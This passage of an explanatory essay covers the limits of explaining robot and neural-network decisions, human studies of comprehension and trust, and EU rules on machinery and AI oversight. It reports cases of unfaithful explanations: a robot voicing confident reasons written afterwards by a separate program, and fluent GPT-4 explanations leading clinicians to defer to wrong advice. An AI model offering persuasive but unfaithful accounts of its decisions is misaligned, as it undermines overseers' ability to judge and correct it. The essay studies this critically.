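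Another of Rao's results concerns models whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. Someone could describe such a model by dividing the range of each input into steps and listing one answer for each combination. With ten steps, two inputs need 100 answers and ten inputs need 10 billion. The result shows that a list of that length is enough, but not that it is necessary. Rao also gives a lower limit on the error of short explanations, but as stated it would apply even to a robot that never moves, which a short explanation can describe without error.

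An explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold close to one situation. If a model's output changes gradually with its input, the output is almost the same in nearby situations, so "it does the same as it did here" is accurate enough.

### What scores for each input can hide

Many heat maps like the one on the nurse's tablet use feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on a family of methods that includes two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods have two properties:

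- They are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input, such as a black image.
- They are linear, which means that if the output is just a sum of separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

A network with a single input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is the brightness of the sign and the output measures how strongly the network favours turning back. Network A outputs 0.3 for a black sign and 0.8 for the sign as it is, and its output rises if the sign gets slightly brighter. Network B gives the same two outputs, but its output falls if the sign gets slightly brighter. Completeness forces the same score on both:

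score = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a brighter sign would make the robot more or less likely to turn back.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of inputs and for any two local behaviours a person might want to tell apart. In the worst case, the person's rate of correct detections is no higher than their rate of false alarms, which is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the network could be any member of a flexible family, that the reference lies outside the range of changes the person is asking about, and that the person has only the scores to go on.

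The scores might be more informative for networks produced by real training, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Some simpler methods did better on tables of data, but on images every method tested did about as badly as guessing.

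One reply is to score groups of pixels instead of single pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels in an image of a sign are. It also proves a positive result for scores for groups of inputs.

A more direct solution is to run the network again with changed inputs, as the engineers did when they erased the sign. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they didn't rely on scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a test might need. They assume that the output never changes faster than the input, and look for a change of more than 1% in the output when the inputs change by up to 5%. With one input, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of revealing such a change, so five trials have at least a 92% chance. With ten inputs, all ten random values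 may have to fall in the right range at once, so the test could need roughly 20,000 trials. At ScaleVLA's speed of 216 milliseconds per reading, that would take 72 minutes. With 30 inputs, the test could need about two trillion trials.

Testing the sign as a single object keeps the number small. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of interpretability are "not impossible to achieve", provided people first define exactly what they want to find out.

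### Reasons that fix a decision

A partial guarantee can use a sufficient reason instead of imitation or scores. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the input that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if dropping any one of its facts would break that guarantee. The most useful sufficient reason is usually the one with the fewest facts.

Suppose a robot follows this rule:

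Stop if a person is near, or if the robot is fast and the floor is wet.

The robot is moving fast on a dry floor with a person nearby, and it stops. With a person nearby, it would stop in all four combinations of speed and floor condition. If nobody were near, it would keep going at the same speed on the same dry floor. The smallest sufficient reason for stopping is therefore "a person is near", and the other two facts, though true, are irrelevant.

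If the floor had been wet, there would have been two minimal reasons, "a person is near" and "the robot is fast and the floor is wet". Removing any fact from either would make it insufficient, but the first has fewer facts.

The explanation "A person is near" is short and exactly true, and the operator can also learn from it that the robot will stop whenever a person is near. It avoids Yampolskiy's dilemma because it is not a copy of the whole rule. Rao's central theorem doesn't rule it out either, because the explanation doesn't cover what the robot does when nobody is near.

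Such reasons are hard to find in a large network. With 100 yes-or-no facts, fixing one leaves 2^99 combinations of the others, or about 6 × 10^29. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard several such questions are to answer for decision trees and neural networks.

| Question | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
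| Would changing at most *k* facts alter the decision? | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* facts? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" and "quickly" mean that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, such as a combination of the other facts that changes the decision. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, and would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

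Decision trees are easier to check than neural networks because, once some facts are fixed, a computer can go through the leaves that are still possible and see whether they all give the same decision. But even with a readable model like a tree, it is hard to find the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision.

These results assume yes-or-no inputs, the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP, and similar conjectures about the harder classes. They also concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to explain than the table suggests. Most definitions of interpretability depend on what people understand, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the definitive notion of it.

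### The largest networks with proved reasons

In a camera image, the facts are the values of the pixels. Researchers usually allow the other pixels to vary only slightly, so a proved reason holds only for images close to the original. Even small changes can matter. In an example from *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), changing a single pixel made a network classify a red traffic light as green.

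The basic method starts with every pixel fixed, then does the following for each one in turn:

1. It lets the pixel vary within the limit, together with any pixels it has already freed.
2. A program called a verifier checks whether any allowed combination of values changes the decision.
3. If the verifier proves that none does, the pixel stays free. Otherwise it becomes part of the reason.

The freed pixels have to vary together because a network can sometimes do without either one of two parts of an image, but not without both. If it can recognise a sign from either the left or the right half, covering one half doesn't change its output, but covering both does.

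Many verifiers work through the network layer by layer and calculate bounds on what it can output. Suppose the bounds show that the score for turning back stays between 2.1 and 3.0, and the score for going on stays between 0.4 and 1.9. The robot then turns back in every allowed case. If the two ranges overlap, the bounds prove nothing, because they may be wider than the true ranges. The verifier must then split the problem into smaller parts, and the number of parts can grow exponentially.

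The largest network with published reasons of this kind appears to be an image classifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025). It has 17.2 million parameters and classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels, and its developers trained it specifically so that verifiers could handle it. On average over three images, each explanation took 1.8 hours and contained 733 input features. For 467 of these features, the verifier found a change that altered the decision. The other 266 remained unresolved, so some may not have been needed.

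Rho has about 300 times as many parameters as this network, and ScaleVLA's backbone has about 32,000 times as many. Larger images add to the problem. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports that the pixel-by-pixel method's running time rises steeply with image size. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels, so at up to a minute per pixel, a single explanation could take up to 35 days.

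A VLA would also need a different kind of proof. The networks in these studies output one of a few labels, whereas a VLA outputs a chunk of movements, so engineers would first have to define "turning back" in terms of those movements. They would also have to either fix the starting noise, which would limit the proof to that one draw, or let it vary, which would give the verifier even more inputs to cover.

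Researchers have found ways to speed up the search. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that first finds a reason in a smaller, simplified network, built so that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each pixel could contribute at worst, which lets it free many pixels at once. For a network that recognises traffic signs, this reduced the average time from 185 seconds to 7. The paper also reports the first formal explanations for a small version of ResNet, a widely used type of image network. But according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026), verifiers "still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks".

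### When a proved reason consists of pixels

Even if verifiers could handle a VLA, their proofs might not help a nurse. In Boumazouza and colleagues' tests with traffic signs, the average reason contained 322 pixels, and the other pixels could change by only 1% of the brightness range. In the care home, such a proof would show that the robot will turn back as long as 322 particular pixels keep their exact values and no other pixel changes by more than 1%. This could be true but useless to her, because the camera image would change by more than that as soon as the robot rolled forward a few centimetres, and the proof would no longer apply. It also would not cover the same corridor without the sign.

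A different problem arises when a network is so stable that no small change to the image can alter its decision. The smallest sufficient reason then contains no pixels at all. An engineer could rule out camera noise as the cause of the turn, but the nurse still wouldn't know why the robot turned.

Engineers can still learn from reasons made of pixels. *VeriX* (2022) describes a test on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera on its wing. The proved reasons included the white lines, but also an area at the bottom middle of the image that people might not expect to matter. An engineer could investigate that area, although the proof does not show what the network responds to there.

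Some researchers therefore state the reasons for a network's output in larger units. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) uses features that a network has learned by comparing images with stored examples. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with concepts. A proof might then show that a feature labelled "yellow sign" is enough to make the robot turn back, but not that the feature is active only when a yellow sign is present. Someone would have to test that separately, as with features that researchers name using sparse autoencoders.

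### A theorem that would change the picture

A proof that P = NP would remove the theoretical barrier in Barceló and colleagues' comparison, since all the problems in it would then have solutions that are fast by the mathematical definition. But such a method could still be far too slow for a network with billions of parameters, and the reasons it found would still consist of pixels.

A theorem about a particular type of network might be more useful. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that this structure reduces the number of checks needed to find the smallest reason from exponential to logarithmic. No comparable result exists for VLAs, which rely on combinations of inputs throughout. Even limited combinations make the problem much harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break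 Explainability?* proves that finding the smallest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for additive models that allow them.

For the care home, the ideal theorem would be about objects that a nurse can see:

For every image of this corridor with a yellow sign on the floor, and for every draw of noise, the robot turns back.

To prove this, engineers would need a mathematical description of all those images. They could build a computer model of the corridor that generates an image from the positions of the robot and the sign, and the lighting. A verifier would then have to check the robot's network for every combination of positions and lighting. The engineers would still have to test whether the model matches what the real camera records, and whether nurses understand the result. A broader theorem could be that every decision on a drinks round has a sufficient reason of at most five facts from an agreed list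 of this kind.

The opposite result would be a proof that any policy good enough for an ordinary job, such as carrying drinks, must make a certain share of its everyday decisions for reasons too long for a person to follow. This would support Yampolskiy's view much more strongly than the counting argument does. The proof would have to apply to policies that can do the job, not to rules picked at random or the hardest cases anyone can construct. Nobody has proved either kind of theorem for a VLA.

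## Do operators understand the explanations, and trust the robot rightly?

Researchers can only find out whether a nurse understands an explanation by testing it with people, even if they have proved that the explanation is true. They also need to watch what she does afterwards, since someone who understands a robot well may still rely on it too much or too little.

### Measuring comprehension

In the most common test, people see an explanation of what a robot has done and then predict what it will do next. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a version for a robot that joins in when two people are talking. Participants watch clips that stop just before the robot intervenes. In one task, they try to infer what the robot will do from the clip and an explanation. In a later task, they predict its decision before seeing any explanation. The later task is stricter because an explanation shown with the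 clip may give away the answer.

People can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. A nurse who would stop at a wet floor herself might guess that the robot will too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the prediction test to language models and guards against this by asking participants to write down how they reached each prediction. The instructions discourage reasons based only on personal opinion.

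In other tests, people look for a mistake, such as a plan that could end in a collision. This is closer to what a supervisor does. People who are good at predicting a system's behaviour are not always good at catching its errors.

Questionnaires are quicker than either kind of test, but people's feeling that they understand is a poor guide to whether they do. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports a trade-off between how satisfied people were with explanations of an AI agent and how good their decisions were. People may also misjudge their own trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave people a second task to do while they supervised an unfamiliar robot. This revealed changes in trust that the participants did not report in the survey. Betting is another way to measure trust without relying on what people say. In *Impact of Different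 Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on whether a robot will succeed, before and after they see it in action, and lose two dollars each time they bet on it and it fails.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured both how much people trusted a robot and how well they could predict its actions. The robot had learned from 64 human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. It combined a planner that used named actions, such as "push" and "twist", with a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

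The researchers divided 150 people into five groups and showed everyone two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. Four groups also saw an explanation. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt on the same bottle, without any explanation, and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action, choosing from a list of eight. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

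| Explanation shown with the first videos | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| The planner's steps, shown live | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces on the gripper, shown live | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| A text summary at the end | 70.1 | 59.3% |

People who read the text summary trusted the robot least, yet they predicted its actions 11 percentage points better than people who got no explanation. A maker who measured only trust would have rejected a useful explanation. Someone who correctly predicts that a robot will drop the bottle understands it but has good reason not to trust it. Edmonds and colleagues nonetheless treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, on the presumption that people trust a robot more if they can predict it.

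The results for the force display suggest that the most faithful explanation is not always the most helpful. The robot opened significantly more bottles when it used both the forces and the planner than when it used the planner alone. Yet people who saw the forces did not predict its actions significantly better than people who saw only the video. People learned more from the planner's steps, although those steps left out part of what determined the robot's next action.

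Even the best group was wrong more than a third of the time, after watching a robot do one short task with one bottle. The test shows only that people had learned the usual order of the robot's actions, and they could have learned that it twists after it pushes without knowing why. The most useful display came from a planner with named steps, which a VLA does not have.

### Finding mistakes

Engineers who favour readable parts expect people to be able to check a robot's rules before it moves. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people from the general public and from research groups that specialise in formal specifications. Each participant judged 30 cases from a simulated game of capture the flag. Each case showed the starting positions on a grid and a specification of where the robots had to be, or must not be, and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan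 that met the specification would win the game, at least one could lose, or no plan could meet it.

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", and were usually right about the valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they had found it. A safety inspector who did this would miss specifications that allow failures.

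Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols do not seem to have been the main problem. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better than others, but the 13 most familiar with them were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

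Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret such specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) does report such a test, in which people read a new, layered notation for a block-sorting robot faster and more accurately than the standard one. But the researchers recruited only 25 people, all with a scientific or technical background, and excluded those who scored poorly, so the result describes people who could already read such notation.

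These findings weaken the case for readable robots but don't refute it, because the participants were new to the game and had not practised checking specifications. A nurse would find "the robot never drives closer than half a metre" much easier to check than a rule about several agents at different times. But a maker can't call a rule intelligible just because each word in it has a meaning.

The largest experiments on noticing mistakes concern apartment prices, not robots. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some people had a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others had one that used eight. Some could see the model's formula, and others only its output.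 In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, as Rudin would expect. But they followed its good estimates no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

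The likely reason is that the formula took up their attention. In the fourth experiment, the gap almost disappeared when participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but it suggests a simple precaution. The nurse's tablet could ask her whether the robot was right to turn back, and only then show her the robot's reason.

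She could have the same problem with the care-home robot. She might understand that it turns back at yellow signs and still not notice that someone left today's sign out after the floor dried.

### Calibrated trust

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, argue that explanations should aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the robot can do. People overuse a robot they trust too much and stop using one they trust too little. Makers often say that explanations will increase trust, which the paper argues is the wrong aim.

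To trust a robot rightly, people need to know how its reliability varies between situations as well as how reliable it is on average. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a vehicle that has learned mostly from motorway driving and does worse in cities. Its driver needs to trust it less in cities, but also needs an overall estimate of its reliability for places that are new to both driver and vehicle. Sanneman and Shah add that a robot may be good at its task and bad at explaining it, so people also need to know how reliable its explanations are.

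Researchers can measure calibration by comparing how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose one nurse accepts 90% of the robot's decisions, whether good or bad, while another accepts 90% of the good ones but only 20% of the bad ones. Only the second nurse can usually tell when the robot is wrong. An explanation that led nurses to accept more good and bad decisions alike would look like a success on a questionnaire but make the residents less safe.

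A failed guarantee can lead people to trust the robot too much or too little, depending on which half fails. If the explanation is persuasive but false, people rely on the robot too much. The nurse who believes the robot turned back to let a sleeping resident rest may start to trust its judgement about who needs rest. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to the model even when its recommendations were wrong.

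Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people short videos of two simulated robots playing a difficult version of noughts and crosses. Both robots chose their moves with the same neural network, but in two of the three groups, one robot gave reasons for its moves. Viewers found that robot livelier and more human-like, but did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. Its reasons came from a separate program, which used 12 hand-written rules to justify each move after the network had chosen it. The reasons sounded confident and sensible, and viewers could not have told from the robot's speech that the network hadn't produced them.

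People tend to ignore an explanation they can't understand, even if it is true, and may give up on the robot. Suppose the care-home robot rightly stops because a resident's walking frame is sticking out of a doorway, and its screen reports the strengths of five numbered features. The nurse can't see the frame from where she stands. After a few such stops, she may switch the robot off and carry the water herself, even if it completes 95% of its rounds. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports that researchers often link the uptake of AI in factories to operators' trust, and that some blame slow adoption on outputs people find hard to understand. It also mentions concerns that fear of failure makes workers less productive. These reports show what specialists believe, which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which people abandon a good robot.

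### Following a robot that has already failed

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance, the robot gave no explanation. Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and their colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and had a robot lead them to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped, and a researcher said it had broken down. A hidden person controlled it throughout. The team then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had entered through.

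According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers followed the robot no matter how badly it had performed a few minutes earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Time pressure seems to explain why people followed the faulty robot. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that people saw the robot as an authority figure in the smoke. Students may also have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm in a university experiment. Still, the warning wasn't enough. People followed the robot even after being told that it had broken down, although this explanation was true, simple and highly relevant.

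### Robots that run on learned policies

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training judge general-purpose robot models. They used real results from three published evaluations, including one of OpenVLA. Their online participants, 101 after exclusions, each considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. Before each video, they saw some combination of four facts:

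- the robot's estimated chance of success
- its most likely way of failing
- its success rate on a similar task
- how it had failed at that similar task

Most participants called all four explanations useful, including the descriptions of failures. But only the estimated chance of success made them significantly better at predicting whether the robot would succeed. With that estimate, they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate.

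The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred their predictions from how far they agreed that they felt confident of the robot's success. The researchers counted any agreement as a prediction of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. The test also could not show the main benefit of a failure description. Someone who knows that a robot tends to drop vases can stand ready to catch one, even if they can't predict whether it will drop this one.

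Participants were most confident when the estimated chance of success averaged only about 76%. The robot would fail about one time in four at that rate, which suggests people treat a fairly good figure as near-certain.

The estimates in this study were also better than a real robot's would be, because the researchers presented measured success rates as the robot's own estimates. A real VLA would have to estimate its own chances of success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines how well VLAs do this, but only in simulation and mostly on tasks similar to their training. It warns that a policy whose confidence is accurate may still fail often.

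In *Learning to Assist* (2026), people worked alongside a robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA) and then answered questions about trust and teamwork. The study compared a version that replanned often with one that carried out longer movements under extra steering. It did not compare different explanations. About once per trial, the robot failed badly enough that someone had to reset it by hand. The researchers suspect that these failures spoiled people's experience. If so, the participants sensibly based their trust on what they saw, and no explanation should have raised it.

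Unlike the nurse, these participants were online volunteers, students, passers-by or people in a laboratory session, and most judged a robot they would never see again. The nurse would know her building and its residents far better than they knew their tasks, which should help her catch mistakes. But she would also be busier, and she might stop checking the robot after seeing it succeed so often.

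### Trust after an error

After a failure, a maker may want the robot to explain itself so that people trust it again. Restoring trust is desirable only if that trust is warranted. The nurse should know if engineers have retrained the network so that the robot no longer turns back at dry floors, but without such a fix, an explanation that restores her trust leads her to trust the robot more than she should.

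The evidence suggests that explanations have a modest and temporary effect. In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, people who received an explanation of the robot's behaviour at first trusted the robot differently from people who did not. The difference disappeared after several trials, apparently because participants had by then seen for themselves what the robot did. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) studied people who saw a robot fail repeatedly. Their trust before a failure predicted their trust afterwards, but the number of earlier failures did not. They also rated failures of planning or grasping as more serious than freezing.

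Robots can also get worse, for instance after a software update, and people used to the old version may not notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* reports that explanations comparing an agent's old and new behaviour helped people avoid overtrusting an agent that had got worse. After every retraining, a care home could show its nurses a corridor where the new network acts differently from the old one, and test them on it before the robot goes back to work.

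### How many trials, and how much time

Suppose a maker wants to promise that nurses misunderstand fewer than 1% of the robot's explanations. The calculation is the same as for the 59 clean trials, with 0.99 in place of 0.95:

0.99^298 = 0.0500 (just above 5%)

0.99^299 = 0.0495

A run of 299 trials without failure would support the promise with 95% confidence. If a nurse misunderstands once, the maker needs 473 trials with no other failure.

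The trials also have to be independent, and answers from the same person are not. If 30 nurses give ten answers each, the maker has 300 answers, but a nurse who has grasped the robot's habits will tend to get all ten right. Statisticians correct for this with a formula, in which *n* is the total number of answers, *m* the number per nurse, and *r* the correlation between answers from the same nurse:

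independent answers ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 answers give about as much information as 107 independent ones (300 / 2.8). Even if all 300 were right, they would only support an upper limit of about 2.8% on the rate of wrong answers.

Lucky guesses increase the number of trials needed. If the nurse only has to say whether the robot will go on or turn back, someone who understands nothing will be right half the time. A misunderstanding rate of 1% would then produce wrong answers in only 0.5% of trials, and the maker would need 598 trials without a wrong answer to rule it out. A question with eight possible answers, like the one Edmonds and colleagues used, would require far fewer trials. But the best groups in their experiment were wrong about 36% of the time, so a maker would probably see a failure within the first few questions.

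Time is a separate limit. Trinh and colleagues print an example of the reasoning text that DeepThinkVLA writes before it turns on a stove. It is 52 words long. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person needs

52 / 240 × 60 = 13 seconds

to read it. The robot writes a new text every ten control steps. It worked only in simulation, but if a real one took 20 steps a second without pausing to write, ten steps would last half a second. By the time the operator had finished one text, the robot would have written 26 more. A robot driving at half a metre per second would also have covered 6.5 metres while the operator was looking at the screen.

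Text like this can help someone investigate an incident afterwards, but a nurse can't supervise a moving robot by reading it, whatever the law may say about human oversight.

### What designers reply

Designers have several answers to this, and the simplest is to summarise. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites work in which explanations at several levels of detail improved people's comprehension, but also a study in which some robot explanations helped neither understanding nor decisions. A summary such as "going back, corridor blocked" takes a second or two to read. But it is a new explanation, written by the program that shortened the text, so engineers would have to test its faithfulness separately.

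Another approach is to explain only what people find puzzling. Gebellí and colleagues' robot in the rehabilitation unit waits until a nurse asks. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a list of the actions a particular user would expect. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it doesn't explain the same thing twice. When it drives to the dishwasher, for example, it says that the dishwasher door is closed and that it intends to open the door. This spares people a lot of reading and suits a robot with explicit beliefs and plans.

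Both designs depend on people being surprised, which is a weakness when they trust the robot too much. The volunteers in the smoke had little time to be puzzled, and the people who priced apartments failed to notice that a one-bedroom flat had three bathrooms. A nurse who finds the story about the sleeping resident natural will not ask for more. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* therefore recommends interrupting people on purpose, for instance by making them say why the machine might be wrong before they accept its advice. Nurses on a busy ward would soon click through such questions unless they were rare.

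Training people may help them understand a robot more than wording its explanations better. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a method from mathematics teaching, in which pupils find and correct mistakes in worked solutions. Participants learned how two simulated robots behave on a small grid. One robot delivers a package, avoids mud and tends to pass a charging station. Some participants had to correct a wrong route the robot took, or put their reasoning into words, which helped them remember the robot's behaviour over time. Those who reasoned about what the robot was trying to gain or avoid predicted its behaviour best.

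Narayan also notes that people in earlier studies seemed to reach only a certain level of understanding of robots with subtle behaviour, however they were taught. These robots were far simpler than a VLA. The researchers knew exactly how strongly each one favoured a clean route over a short one, so they could pick the examples that taught this best. Nobody has a list of such preferences for a VLA. A trainer could still show nurses recordings of the robot's real mistakes and ask them what went wrong, which is close to what Siu and colleagues suggest when they compare checking a specification with the work of auditors.

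### The study that is needed

A study that could settle the matter would put a VLA robot on real drinks rounds in several care homes for a few months. Engineers would first confirm, by editing images and text as described earlier, which of its explanations are faithful. They would then assign the nurses at random to four groups:

- One group gets no explanations.
- One gets only explanations that have passed the tests.
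- One gets equally fluent explanations that a language model has made up.
- One gets only the robot's success rate for that kind of trip.

A colleague would check on every resident so that no one would go thirsty because of an invented explanation. The nurses would have agreed beforehand that some explanations might be false.

The researchers would regularly ask the nurses, without showing them any explanation, to predict what the robot would do in a corridor where they hadn't seen it. They would also stage a few errors, some on quiet afternoons and some during the morning rush, and record who stepped in. Halfway through, they would update the network and see how long the nurses took to notice what had changed.

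If true explanations helped the nurses predict the robot's behaviour and catch its errors, and invented ones did not, the makers would have evidence that explanations can inform operators. If both kinds made the nurses rely on the robot more, whether or not it was right, the explanations would only persuade them. If the nurses who saw only a success rate did as well as the others, a care home would have little reason to pay for explanations on the ward, though an accident investigator might still want them.

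## What certification requires, and what follows when a robot cannot be explained

Billard and colleagues claim that no regulatory agency would approve robots for safety-critical work unless people can predict their behaviour and the robots meet performance guarantees. They add that makers must be able to explain and correct failures, which they consider unfeasible with deep learning alone. If they are right, nobody needs to campaign for intelligible robots, because regulators will not approve unintelligible ones for places such as care homes.

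In the European Union, the makers of most machines assess their own designs, sign a declaration that the machine meets the legal requirements, and attach the CE mark. The claim is therefore wrong to assume that a regulator examines each robot before anyone can buy it. As of early December 2026, a 2006 directive still governs the declaration, and it has no provisions on machine learning.

### The new Machinery Regulation

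A stricter law, Regulation 2023/1230, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It requires outside assessment for six categories of product. One category is safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Another is machines with such systems built in.

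Whether an outside body has to examine the care-home robot therefore depends on which part of it protects people. If a laser scanner and a short program keep the robot half a metre from everyone, the maker can assess it without an outside body, even if a vision-language-action model (VLA) chooses every movement. If the safety filter relies on a neural network to spot people in the camera image, an outside body may have to examine that network. The maker could still argue that the network needs no outside examination because its weights stay fixed after sale, so it does not evolve.

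The regulation adds three requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must let people correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. It must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its safety software and keep the data for a year.

The recording rule would not have helped the nurse. The turn in the corridor broke no limit, so the log might contain nothing about it. The records can also be used only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law, and the regulation gives neither the nurse nor the resident a right to see them.

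The regulation comes closest to requiring intelligibility in a section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. As Certifico reproduces it, this section requires makers to adapt the controls of self-evolving machines to their users. The next item requires such a machine, "where relevant", to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why".

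This is a legal demand for reasons, so it is wrong to claim that certification ignores them. But it covers planned actions, whereas the nurse asked about a turn that had already happened. It also sets no failure rate and no test of whether the stated reason is the real one. A maker might try to comply with a screen that reads "going back, corridor blocked", and an assessor would have to decide how much evidence to ask for.

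The rules on stopping are much more definite. The EU regulation requires a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and overrides the start controls. Most machines also need a clearly visible emergency stop that works at all times and creates no additional risks. An inspector can test a stop control by pressing it, but has no comparable way to check a robot's explanation of its behaviour.

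### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers understanding in more detail, but most of its requirements on this will apply to robots only indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products covered by only a few of the Act's articles. The main duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on wording that the Commission has yet to adopt.

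Two of the articles due for transfer concern understanding. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, in this case the care home. The system's instructions must state its purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If a robot has no such ability, its maker could argue that there is nothing to describe.

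Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and notice when something is going wrong (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop the system in a safe state (text reproduced by activemind.legal). Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this problem unevenly between providers and deployers.

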